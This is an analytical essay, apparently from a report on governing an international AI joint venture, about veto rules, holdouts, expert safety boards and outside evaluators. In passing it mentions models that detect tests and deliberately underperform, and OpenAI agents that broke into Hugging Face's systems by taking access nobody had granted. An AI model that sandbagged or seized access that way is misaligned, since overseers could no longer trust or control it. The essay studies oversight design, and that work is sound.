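Governments that hold out rarely ask for cash and usually make an unrelated demand instead, a practice called issue linkage. Asking for something in return can be reasonable. If the release would cost the ninth member €50 million by competing with a local company, compensation of €50 million leaves it no worse off, and unanimity ensures that the others pay it. But the ninth member could also claim that it will lose €300 million, and the others may have no way to check.

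### Hungary and the money for Ukraine

Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister from 2010 to 2026, repeatedly held up EU support for Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. For most of that time, the EU was withholding billions of euros from Hungary over corruption and the independence of its courts.

| When | What Hungary held up | What it wanted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | An €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies | EU money for Hungary | The EU approved Hungary's recovery plan and froze €6.3 billion of other funds instead of €7.5 billion |
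| December 2023 to February 2024 | €50 billion in aid to Ukraine | EU money, and a yearly veto over the aid | Hungary agreed in return for a yearly debate, without a veto |
| Early 2026 to April 2026 | A €90 billion loan to Ukraine and new sanctions on Russia | Russian oil through a pipeline that crosses Ukraine | Ukraine restarted the flow and Hungary gave way |

Hungary gained least from the dispute that ended in February 2024. Its partners had prepared to fund Ukraine without it, which made its consent less valuable. It may have received part of what it wanted earlier, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, released about €10 billion of the money withheld from Hungary the day before the December summit. The Commission said Hungary had qualified for the money by reforming its courts.

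The other governments also found ways to act without Hungary's signature. When Hungary refused to endorse a text on Ukraine in October 2025, the European Council (2025), made up of the EU's national leaders, recorded that 26 of them "firmly supported" the text. In December, Denmark, which then chaired ministers' meetings, did the same with a text on admitting new members, according to Agence Europe's *26 EU Member States reiterate their support for enlargement process*. This method works for statements of opinion, but it can't create a legal obligation or raise money.

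On 12 December 2025, the members also used a bolder workaround to keep about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets frozen. Until then, the freeze lapsed unless all 27 members renewed it every six months, so any one of them could have freed the money by refusing. The members invoked Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which lets a qualified majority take emergency economic measures, and banned the return of the assets indefinitely. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the ban. The freeze now continues by default, so a single member can no longer demand concessions in exchange for renewing it.

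Hungary's government called this use of Article 122 illegal. The article mentions severe economic difficulties such as energy shortages, and it is debatable whether a war in a neighbouring country qualifies. The majority had in effect chosen the legal category that didn't need Hungary's consent. If majorities do this often, small countries will have less reason to trust the vetoes they have been promised. The same could happen in an AI venture whose statutes required unanimity for scaling policy but a simple majority for emergencies, because many decisions could plausibly count as either.

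A week later, the leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion for 2026 and 2027, according to the conclusions of the European Council (2025). Many had wanted to fund the loan from the frozen assets. Belgium, where a financial company holds most of them, objected that it might have to repay Russia, so the EU would instead borrow on the markets and guarantee the debt with its own budget. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic agreed on condition that they bore none of the cost.

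Hungary had opted out of paying for the loan but could still block it, because using the EU budget as a guarantee meant amending the long-term budget rules, which required all 27 members to agree. In late January 2026, a Russian strike on a pumping station stopped the oil that Hungary and Slovakia received through Ukraine. Hungary blamed Ukraine for not restarting the flow and made its consent conditional on the oil resuming. Just Security's *Hungary’s Election Is Already Paying Dividends for the EU and Ukraine* points out that Hungary had been blocking the aid and sanctions long before the oil stopped.

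Orbán lost the election of 12 April to Péter Magyar, but Hungary's veto held until 22 April, when EU ambassadors approved the loan and the sanctions as oil was about to flow again. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, calls the resumption of oil flows the direct reason for Hungary's change of position. The EU had meant to announce the sanctions in February, on the anniversary of the invasion, according to Michigan Public's *EU approves a $106 billion loan package to help Ukraine* (2026).

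### Finland and Sweden wait for NATO

NATO often settles routine matters by a silence procedure, in which officials circulate a draft that stands unless an ally objects by a deadline. But to admit a new member, all the allies must agree to invite it, and each must then ratify its accession, usually through its parliament. A reluctant ally can hold out at either stage.

Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO on 18 May 2022, three months after the invasion of Ukraine. Turkey blocked the first step, accusing both countries, and Sweden in particular, of sheltering Kurdish militants. It lifted its objection on 28 June, after they promised to deal quickly with its extradition requests and to drop their restrictions on arms exports to Turkey. By the autumn, all of the 30 allies except Turkey and Hungary had ratified their accession.

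Finland and Sweden had hoped to join together, but Turkey was more satisfied with Finland. Both holdouts ratified Finland's accession in March 2023, and it joined on 4 April. A tougher Swedish terrorism law took effect that June. In July, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, promised to send Sweden's accession to parliament, and Sweden promised to support Turkey's bid for closer ties with the EU. Erdoğan later linked ratification to American approval of a sale of F-16 fighter jets. Turkey's parliament approved Sweden's accession on 23 January 2024, and three days later the US government notified Congress of the $23 billion sale.

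Hungary never published a clear list of demands, though its politicians complained that Swedes had insulted Hungarian democracy. On 23 February 2024 it agreed to buy four Swedish Gripen fighters, and its parliament approved Sweden's accession three days later. Sweden joined NATO on 7 March, almost 22 months after applying.

Turkey's demands were partly legitimate. It had fought Kurdish militants for decades, and it could fairly ask how a country it would have to defend treated them. It had also requested the F-16s in 2021, before either country applied. But the jets had nothing to do with Sweden's fitness for NATO, and the two issues were linked only because Turkey could block Sweden's entry. The delay also did less harm than it might have, because the United Kingdom had promised to help both applicants if they were attacked, and no attack came. Members of an AI venture may have no such temporary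 protection while they wait for permission to fix a dangerous model.

### Holdouts after Orbán

Hungary's new government dropped some of its predecessor's objections but still used its veto to seek concessions. In September 2026, it made its support for Ukraine's EU membership conditional on laws protecting minorities, according to Euronews' *Another Hungarian veto slows Ukraine's EU accession process* (2026). Ukraine has a Hungarian minority, so this demand at least concerned the country applying.

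Other members asked for favours too. Népszava's *Elkezdett ragadni az orbáni példa* (2026), drawing on an analysis by the Financial Times, describes how three of them used the sanctions on Russia:

- Greece held up a package in the summer because it would have banned ships from carrying Russian liquefied gas to other parts of the world. Greek shipowners won an exemption for some contracts signed before the war.
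- In September, when the sanctions on individuals needed renewal, France asked the EU to take the billionaire Alisher Usmanov off the list. The EU did so, and the next day Azerbaijan pardoned a French citizen serving ten years for spying. European diplomats connected the two events, but France did not confirm an exchange and cited national security.
- Luxembourg then asked for the removal of another businessman, Mikhail Fridman, who was claiming $16 billion from it over his frozen wealth. He came off the list as well.

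The members renewed the sanctions on about 3,000 other people and organisations for three years, much longer than usual, partly to avoid the same bargaining a few months later. These cases make it hard to blame the problem on Orbán's personality. Under unanimity, even a government that supports the common policy can demand something in return for its vote, and once France had obtained a favour, Luxembourg had a precedent for seeking one too.

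### Ways to decide without everyone

Under qualified majority voting, the EU's usual method for making laws, no country can block a proposal alone. A proposal usually needs the support of at least 15 countries with at least 65 percent of the EU's population, but it needs 20 countries if it comes from neither the Commission nor the EU's foreign policy chief. Opponents can usually block a proposal with either 13 countries or at least four countries that together have more than 35 percent of the population. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half the population but would still need a fourth country, while the 13 smallest countries could block a law with about a tenth of the population. Hungary, with 2 percent, would need many allies to block a law, and each might want something different.

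Constructive abstention keeps the unanimity rule but also lets a country stay out of a decision without blocking it. The country abstains, formally explains why, and need not apply the decision, but it accepts that the decision binds the EU and must not undermine it. The decision fails if the abstaining countries make up at least a third of the members and at least a third of the EU's population. In 2022, Austria, Ireland and Malta used this option when the EU began paying for weapons for Ukraine, and they contributed to other supplies instead. The option suits a country that objects to taking part, but a holdout has no reason to use it, because abstaining would give up the consent it hopes to trade for concessions.

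The treaties also contain passerelle clauses, which let the EU change the voting rule without rewriting a treaty. Under the foreign policy clause, national leaders can agree unanimously to let their ministers decide certain matters by qualified majority. A more general clause also requires the European Parliament's consent, and any national parliament can block the change within six months. Neither clause covers military or defence matters.

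A country can demand more for agreeing to switch from unanimity to majority voting than for any other consent it gives, because it also gives up the leverage of every later veto. An AI venture that started with unanimity and hoped to relax it later would face the same obstacle. Founders who eventually want majority voting should write the switch and its date into the statutes before any member has a veto to protect.

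Orbán's defeat prompted a new attempt at reform. At the start of September 2026, eleven countries, including Germany, France and Spain, sent a letter asking the EU's foreign policy chief to explore majority voting in selected cases. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*, they also wanted more constructive abstention and an end to linking foreign policy with unrelated disputes. Switching to majority voting requires unanimity, and eleven countries would be four short of even a qualified majority. France made its request about Usmanov the same month it signed the letter.

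On 6 October, the Commission proposed using the clauses for sanctions, other foreign policy, human rights and measures against tax fraud. It also wanted majority votes on intermediate steps in membership talks, though admitting a country would still require unanimity, according to Albanian Daily News' *EU Roadmap for a Larger Union* (2026). To reassure governments, the Commission pointed to two safeguards. Under the EU's existing emergency brake in foreign policy, a country can stop a majority vote by giving "vital and stated reasons of national policy", and ministers can then refer the question to national leaders, who must decide unanimously. The Ioannina mechanism lets a group too small to block a proposal insist on further talks. The brake would bring back the veto, but a government that used it to free a billionaire from sanctions would have to explain why this was vital to national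 policy.

The leaders only "took note" of the proposal on 15 October, according to Europa Press' *Los líderes europeos defienden reformar la UE para prepararla a su ampliación* (2026). The New Union Post's *European Council left EU enlargement without a real strategy* (2026) found no sign in the leaders' conclusions of a new approach to internal reform. Hungary's election removed the most persistent holdout, but the EU had not moved to majority voting on sanctions by early December 2026.

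### Why states keep unanimity

Small EU countries see unanimity as a possible lifeline, according to Euractiv's *Les Allemands proposent un plan à l'UE pour contourner les vetos nationaux* (2026). They may have little besides their vote, while a large country can usually find allies or put pressure on its partners outside the meeting. An opinion article, EUalive's *Ending the EU foreign-policy veto remains a mirage in the desert* (2026), argues that constructive abstention cannot replace a government's right to refuse a common position it considers contrary to a vital interest. This objection is fair, since an abstaining country still bears the consequences of what the others do in the EU's name.

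Unanimity has also blocked less than its reputation suggests. The EU adopted 21 packages of sanctions against Russia with every member's consent, and the Commission proposed another on 23 November, according to EUalive's *22nd package against Russia* (2026). As with the Security Council's hidden vetoes, however, counting adopted packages misses the measures governments removed to reach agreement, such as the full ban on carrying Russian gas.

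The strongest argument for unanimity is that countries may not comply with decisions they voted against. Maggi and Morelli (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, model countries that repeatedly decide whether to act together, with no court or police force to enforce their decisions. Majority rule then works only if a country that loses a vote would rather comply than see cooperation collapse. If countries don't care enough about future cooperation, unanimity is the best rule available, because no country has to carry out a decision it opposes.

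Suppose complying with a lost vote would cost a country €100 million, and the venture is worth €30 million a year to it. Ignoring interest, the country will comply if it expects at least four more years of cooperation, which are worth €120 million. If it expects rivals to make the venture irrelevant in two years, it will disobey, because it stands to lose only €60 million. A fast AI race therefore weakens majority rule when the delays caused by unanimity are also most harmful.

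In September 2015, EU ministers voted by qualified majority to relocate 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states, over the objections of Hungary, Slovakia, the Czech Republic and Romania. Hungary took in none of them. Poland's government had voted for the plan, but its successor refused to carry it out. In 2020, long after the scheme had expired, the EU's highest court ruled that Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had broken the law.

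Hungary and Slovakia also lost the vote on freezing Russian assets, but in this case the measure worked without their help because nearly all the money was in other countries, mainly Belgium. Belgium's cooperation was essential, and when it objected to lending the money to Ukraine, the other leaders chose another plan instead of outvoting it.

An AI venture could use the same distinction. If its own staff run a model on its own machines, they can release it over two members' no votes, because those members don't have to do anything. A limit on members' national AI programmes is more like the asylum plan, since each government has to enforce it at home. The host of the main data centre is in Belgium's position on any order to stop a run there. The case for unanimity is therefore strongest for rules that members must carry out themselves, and weaker for releases that the venture can carry out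 alone.

### Which AI decisions invite ransom

A holdout can demand the most when delay hurts the others badly, hurts the holdout little, and leaves the others no alternative. Suppose nine members would equally share a €900 million advantage from releasing a model first, and that advantage shrinks by €75 million a month until rivals catch up after a year. Each month of delay then costs the eight willing members about €67 million. If the ninth asks for €50 million worth of extra computing time, even an outrageous demand is cheaper for the eight to pay than to argue over for a month.

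| Decision, if it needs every member's consent | What waiting costs the others | Scope for ransom |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | Some lost benefits, while a controlled service can continue | Usually low |
| Releasing a model ahead of rivals | A shrinking advantage | High |
| Approving the annual budget | Unpaid staff, power bills and chip leases | High, and again every year |
| Replacing a model that has a security hole | New attacks while the old model stays in use | Very high |
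| Halting a dangerous training run | Possibly a disaster | Highest |

Budgets are a special case because members spend heavily before the next vote. A government that asks for a favour before the venture builds its data centre might drive the others away. Once the data centre is built, the others have already paid for it and need that government's consent to switch on the power. Voting on money every five years instead of every year gives holdouts fewer opportunities, as the three-year renewal of sanctions did, but each one is worth more. The EU sets its main spending limits for seven years by unanimity. In October 2026, its members still disagreed strongly about the size of the budget that starts in 2028, according to the *Outlook for the European Council meeting of 15‑16 October 2026* (2026) by EPRS, the European Parliament's research service.

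Training approvals that expire create similar opportunities to extract concessions, because a rival's run would stop unless its approval was renewed. Requiring six of nine votes for renewal would preserve most of the caution without letting one member block a run to get what it wants, since blocking would take four members with compatible demands. Rival powers that insist on individual vetoes would have to accept the risk that another member will use its veto to extract concessions.

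A member can also trade away the permission veto over publishing weights, which looks like the safest veto in the table. For example, a government might block a release because it fears the model could help terrorists make a weapon, then drop its objection when the others offer it a new data centre, even though the model is as dangerous as before. A government's veto protects the public only as long as the government cares more about the danger than about anything the other members can offer.

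## Safety boards and member states as holders of the veto

One argument for giving a safety veto to independent experts instead of governments is that a veto is harder to trade away when its holders want nothing from the other members. But governments pay for the venture, answer to voters and have to carry out its decisions, so they may not accept a veto by unelected experts. Two draft designs take nearly opposite approaches. Hastings-Woodhouse would let a board of experts stop a project run by the US government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would let either the United States or China overrule a technical body.

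### A board that can refuse

In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, Congress would give the board its authority by law. Civilians would lead it, its members would be technical experts, and they would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors working on site. At each checkpoint, the engineers would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. She suggests four checkpoints for each model:

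- before pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data
- after pre-training but before post-training, which improves the model at particular tasks and adds safety features
- before staff use the model internally, with the option of approving some uses and not others
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

The board would hold a permission veto at every checkpoint. If the engineers couldn't make their case, the project would stop, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely. A board that applied her standard strictly might approve nothing for years.

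Her list has no checkpoint for release outside the project. A joint venture would have to add votes on offering a model to the public, publishing its weights and sending them to member states.

### Two nuclear safety bodies

Hastings-Woodhouse borrows from two American agencies with very different powers. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites. It has up to five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. By law they must be respected experts in nuclear safety. The department has to let them into its facilities and respond to their recommendations, which it can reject.

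The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes binding rules for civilian reactors. Like the safety board, it has five members chosen in much the same way, but the law that set it up doesn't require them to have any particular qualification. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to combine the safety board's expertise with the commission's power. She considers advice alone too weak, citing the four physicists who advised the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee in 1945. They were not full members, and nobody had to follow their recommendations.

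The commission has an easier job than an AI board would. It requires reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate this frequency from how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable records for a model more capable than any before it, and a model that detects a test may deliberately perform below its ability.

### Governments that can overrule the experts

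Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at everything. Their draft describes a ban rather than a joint venture. No member could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 used. But the draft divides power between experts and governments in more detail than most proposals for a joint venture.

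In Scher and colleagues' plan, a technical body would track AI chips, monitor training and propose changes to the limits. An Executive Council above it would start with only two members, the United States and China. The Council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues want experts who can act quickly, but they also think no agreement will work without both countries.

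In an emergency, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, could change the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Either power would therefore hold a restriction veto, since it could restore the old limit after a tightening by withholding its approval. The draft also contains a permission veto, because training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could start only after on-site American and Chinese inspectors had both approved them in writing.

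The Council would appoint the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and could recall them. Because the Council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could block a second term, but neither could dismiss a Director-General alone. A Director-General who wanted a second term would therefore have a reason to avoid antagonizing either government.

### One disputed finding under both designs

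In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company had set a doubling as an early warning threshold. It was less sure in a private version of the report, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). There, it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version and calculated from one of the report's indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

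Suppose a venture has the same threshold and, after crossing it, may not start another large run until it has better safeguards. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the engineers would have to convince the board that they were still below a doubling. With an estimate of 1.97 and a lot of uncertainty, they probably couldn't. She doesn't specify the board's size or how many votes it needs, but if it had five members and needed four votes, two doubters could stop the run.

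A slightly different rule could produce the opposite result from the same evidence. METR thought the models might have crossed the threshold but that the risk was low, so a board that had to decide whether the next run was safe enough might approve it. Drafters need to specify whether crossing a threshold automatically stops the work or only triggers further review.

Under the draft agreement's voting rules, the result would depend on when the finding arrived. If it came before an American run started, the Chinese inspector could block the run by refusing to sign. Once the run was under way, the technical body could order a pause, but the United States could veto the order and keep training, because the draft lets Council members veto the technical body's decisions and makes no exception for pauses. China would then have to use the agreement's dispute procedure while the model grew more capable.

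The expert board therefore gives more weight to an uncertain warning, as long as the warning arrives at a checkpoint. Between checkpoints, even a strong board needs someone to tell it that something has changed.

### What outside evaluators could do in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. By mid-October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication of their conclusions. However, the company can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

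These terms are better than those METR had before. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked their review or cut any part of it, but did neither.

OpenAI agreed in November to admit four organisations, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people there for four months, with agreed limits on what they can see (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce, another research organisation, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organisations but said the agreements fell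 short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had suggested.

None of these arrangements appears to let an outsider stop a release. The evaluators investigate, advise and publish, much as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board does. But that board has a legal right to enter the sites it oversees, while METR works at Anthropic by invitation. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

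OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit that oversees the company, can halt releases and has delayed some. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its questions had caused other delays, and that the company had not pushed back. This testimony is the best evidence from 2026 that a safety body can hold up a commercial release.

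The committee's independence is less certain. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the committee's members serve part-time and that all except Kolter also sit on the company's board. The group found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. OpenAI has not explained when or why the two delays happened, so outsiders can't judge whether they prevented any harm.

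A veto over release can also come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, while OpenAI was still training and testing the models. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have prevented the break-in. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by the agents to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Outsiders don't know whether anyone told the committee.

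The incident supports Hastings-Woodhouse's case for checkpoints long before release, but it exposes a gap in them. Her fourth checkpoint applies when people want to give a model more access. OpenAI's agents took access that nobody had offered them, so no request would have reached the board. A board that votes only on requests also needs its own monitors, who can report problems that the engineers have missed or played down.

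### Experts who are also independent

The people best able to judge frontier models often come from the companies that build them. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that an ordinary career in machine learning isn't enough, citing a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. She would recruit from government testing bodies and small research groups such as METR and Redwood Research. But METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks METR would have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it were held to the rules for financial auditors. Strict rules on independence could leave a board with few qualified candidates, but relaxing them could fill it with people close to the developers.

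Money can also tie evaluators to a company, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that they should not own shares in the company they assess. METR probably doesn't lack funds, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to see the company's private data.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying evaluators from a fund to which all the participating companies contribute, so that no company could punish a bad report by withholding a fee. It also proposes fixed terms for evaluators and a waiting period before they can take a job at a company they supervised. A joint venture could similarly set its safety board's budget for several years at a time. Otherwise, members could respond to a veto by cutting the next year's funds.

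Governments aren't neutral judges either. Under Forethought's proposal, they would own most of the venture and profit from its releases. They might also want the model for their armed forces. Governments can also hand safety checks back to the company they are supposed to supervise. Rosenbacke and his co-authors give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. The American regulator let Boeing help check the plane, and two of them later crashed, killing 346 people.

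Experts can also fail by being too cautious. If a board gets the blame for every accident but not for the benefits people lose when it refuses a release, its members can best avoid blame by refusing everything. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. They would judge a decision by the evidence and warnings available at the time, not by its outcome.

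The power to appoint and dismiss board members can become an indirect way to overrule them. If six of nine governments can replace the board whenever they like, those six can also publish a model's weights over its objections, with only a few weeks' delay. A venture could prevent this by ending members' terms in different years and allowing dismissal only for misconduct, as determined by a court. The governments could still change the board's general outlook over time, but not in response to a single model.

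The American limit on members from one party could be adapted to limit members from one country or alliance. In a venture with nine founding states, for example, no more than two of the board's five experts might come from the Five Eyes countries. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president nominate members of the nuclear safety board, and scientific academies in several countries could do the same for an AI board. Governments would still choose the members, but only from people whom other scientists considered competent.

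### Who sees the evidence and who answers for the decision

METR was free to share its main conclusions about Anthropic's rate of progress. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR could at least say that the redactions had affected its findings. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR on points where experts might disagree.

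Member governments would face the same problem. Their votes add little to the experts' judgement if they see only a board's conclusions. But if all nine see the full evidence, each could use it in a national AI programme, and thieves could steal it from any of them. A single board with full access exposes fewer secrets. The draft superintelligence agreement gives information about training runs to the United States and China, while other countries receive sensitive material only if the Council invites them into its discussions.

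The case for governments is stronger on legitimacy. Two of the five experts on a safety board could withhold a medical model from hundreds of millions of people whose taxes paid for it. Voters can remove a government that makes this choice badly, but not an expert with a fixed term. A government can also weigh considerations that a safety board shouldn't, such as whether a release would put many of its citizens out of work.

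Expert boards could include people other than engineers. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain et al., 2026) proposes letting institutions veto military uses of AI research, and giving people who live under surveillance or automated targeting as much say as technical experts. To keep the veto from becoming arbitrary, the paper proposes defining its triggers in advance and allowing appeals. The argument applies better to decisions about who may use a model and for what than to a vote on whether a model might escape during training, because living with the consequences of a system doesn't help someone interpret its test results.

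### Whether safety can be separated from strategy

Hastings-Woodhouse would confine the board to technical safety. It could halt a training run, but it would not decide whether to negotiate with a rival country afterwards. She concedes that there is no clear line between technical safety and geopolitics, since fear of falling behind could make the board accept more risk without intending to. In her example of a model that forecasts world events, the board could test how often the model invents things, but how a rival would react to America having it is not a technical question.

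Her own design would give the board at least one decision that isn't purely technical, which is how much risk the project may accept. Suppose experts estimate that a training run has a 2 percent chance of causing a serious accident, and intelligence agencies expect a rival to finish a similar model in two months. Safety tests can improve that estimate, but they can't determine whether waiting is worth losing the lead.

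A venture could instead let its member states set a risk limit in advance and let the board decide whether each model stays within it. Governments would then judge publicly how much risk to accept, before they knew which model the limit would affect. Hastings-Woodhouse already separates estimating risk from managing it by assigning the estimates to a dedicated monitoring team. The states could still defeat the arrangement by raising the limit whenever a model failed, so any increase should apply only to models whose training hasn't started.

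Even if governments set the risk limit and a board of experts only estimates the risk, the two roles would not be fully separate. Estimates of AI risk are so rough that a board could put the same model's risk at 1 percent or 3 percent without obvious dishonesty. Its experts could therefore raise their estimates if they thought the governments' limit was reckless, or lower them if they feared losing a race. Publishing each member's estimate and reasons would make this easier to notice.

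### What a real power to refuse requires

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop the action while that can still change the outcome. They want each developer to say publicly who can do this, and they reject any answer that lacks a named person, a date, a number that others can check, or a stop that someone has used or tested. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in more reviews, but the test is simple to apply.

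OpenAI's committee partly passes, because it has a named chair and has formally requested a delay twice, but there is no public record of when or why it made those requests. METR's team at Anthropic has a known start date and size, but no power to stop anything.

One proposal bases its ideal AI supervisor on a bank supervisor, who doesn't depend on the bank for pay, can move from a question to a warning to an order, and can freeze a product if the bank doesn't comply. The AI supervisor would have a short public list of actions it could stop, such as large training runs, releases of very capable models and letting agents work outside a closed test environment. The person holding this power would not report to the company's chief executive. There would be a quick way to appeal against a stop, and the supervisor would publish every override with a name and a reason.

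A supervisor with good formal powers may still not use them. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years before it collapsed in 2023, and used many of the powers it had over the bank, but not the strongest one. Rosenbacke and his co-authors would therefore also record and review decisions not to act. A venture's board could hold a yearly drill in which it vetoes the release of a harmless model and observers check that the engineers can't release it.

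A contract can quickly create a safety board with a veto, but the board will probably be weakest when it is most needed. If halting training or deployment would be very expensive, a company may withdraw or move its work abroad. A member state could do the same, unless the venture backs the board's veto with technical locks on its chips and model weights.

### Two keys for a release

Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend requiring two keys for irreversible decisions, so that nobody can act alone. The draft superintelligence agreement applies this idea to training runs by requiring signatures from both American and Chinese inspectors. Requiring both signatures protects each country from being deceived by the other, but not from a mistake that both make.

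A joint venture could allow a model's weights to be published only if its safety board consents and six of its nine member states vote in favour. Assume the same error rates as in the earlier example of an outside reviewer: one harmful release in twenty gets past all nine governments, the board's own tests catch half of those, and the board wrongly refuses 10 percent of good releases.

The states will probably want a way to overrule the board. The table shows what happens if they can overrule it with a large enough vote, assuming the board's objections don't change their minds.

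| Votes needed to overrule the board | Harmful releases that go ahead | Good releases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The states can't overrule it | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| 9 of 9 | 5% | 6.9% |
| 8 of 9 | 5% | 3.0% |
| 7 of 9 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 6 of 9, so the board only advises | 5% | 0.8% |

Even an override that requires unanimity removes all the protection the board provides here, because the board is most useful when all nine governments have made the same mistake, and they will then all vote to overrule it. Raising the threshold from six votes to nine then blocks more good releases without stopping more harmful ones. If harmful and good releases are equally common, an eight-vote override is worth having only if a harmful release does less than about three times the harm of blocking a good one.

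The result changes if the board's written reasons can persuade governments. If those reasons gave each mistaken government an independent 50 percent chance of changing its vote, an eight-vote override of a correct refusal would succeed only about 2 percent of the time. But if the board's mistaken refusals were equally persuasive, the states would almost never override those either. An override therefore helps only if governments can tell a sound objection from a bad one themselves, even though they needed the board to make that judgment.

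Member states should be able to overrule the safety board only when the members can reverse the release. Published weights cannot be recalled, so the states should have no override. The engineers could return with new evidence, the board would have to answer by a fixed date, and an appeal would go to a different panel of experts instead of to the governments. For a controlled service, which the venture can withdraw, eight of the nine states could overrule the board for three months at a time, with each government's name and reasons on the public record.

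An overcautious board might then block every publication of weights for years. Governments could replace its experts as their terms end, and in the meantime they could still offer the model as a controlled service. A state that thinks the board is too lenient can already block a release if three other states join it in voting no.

The venture should require the consent of both the board and six states to go ahead with a run, but not to halt one. If halting also required both, either side could keep a dangerous run going by withholding its consent.

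## Rules for ending a deadlock

If training runs need the consent of both a safety board and six of nine member states, sooner or later the members will argue over one for weeks without approving it or giving it up. A deadlock clause limits how long this can last. It may lower the voting threshold after a fixed time, hand the question to somebody else, or let the members who disagree part ways.

### Intelsat's sixty-day rule

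Each Intelsat member's vote equaled its quota, the share of the cost it agreed to pay, which negotiators based on estimated telephone traffic. The original American quota was 61.0 percent according to the treaty's list, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives 60.1 percent, but the 19 quotas add up to 100 only with the treaty's figure. Countries that joined later could take at most 17 percent between them, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6 percent (50.5 according to Forethought).

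Ordinary decisions in Intelsat needed a majority of the votes cast, which the United States had by itself. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the votes of the largest member plus at least 12.5 points from others. These included the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, prices, the terms for new members, and the fee paid to the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), the American company that represented the United States, for managing the system.

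The European members held 30.5 percent of the votes, and Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 percent. A united Europe could therefore block an important decision at first. For some decisions, however, the votes required beyond the largest member's own fell from 12.5 to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed within 60 days. The United States could then go ahead with Canada, Australia and Japan, whose votes were just enough. The United Kingdom's 8.4 percent alone would not have been. Europe also couldn't prevent a vote by staying away, because the quorum was the largest member's votes plus 8.5 points. According to Forethought, the United States had insisted on bringing Canada, Australia and Japan into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe.

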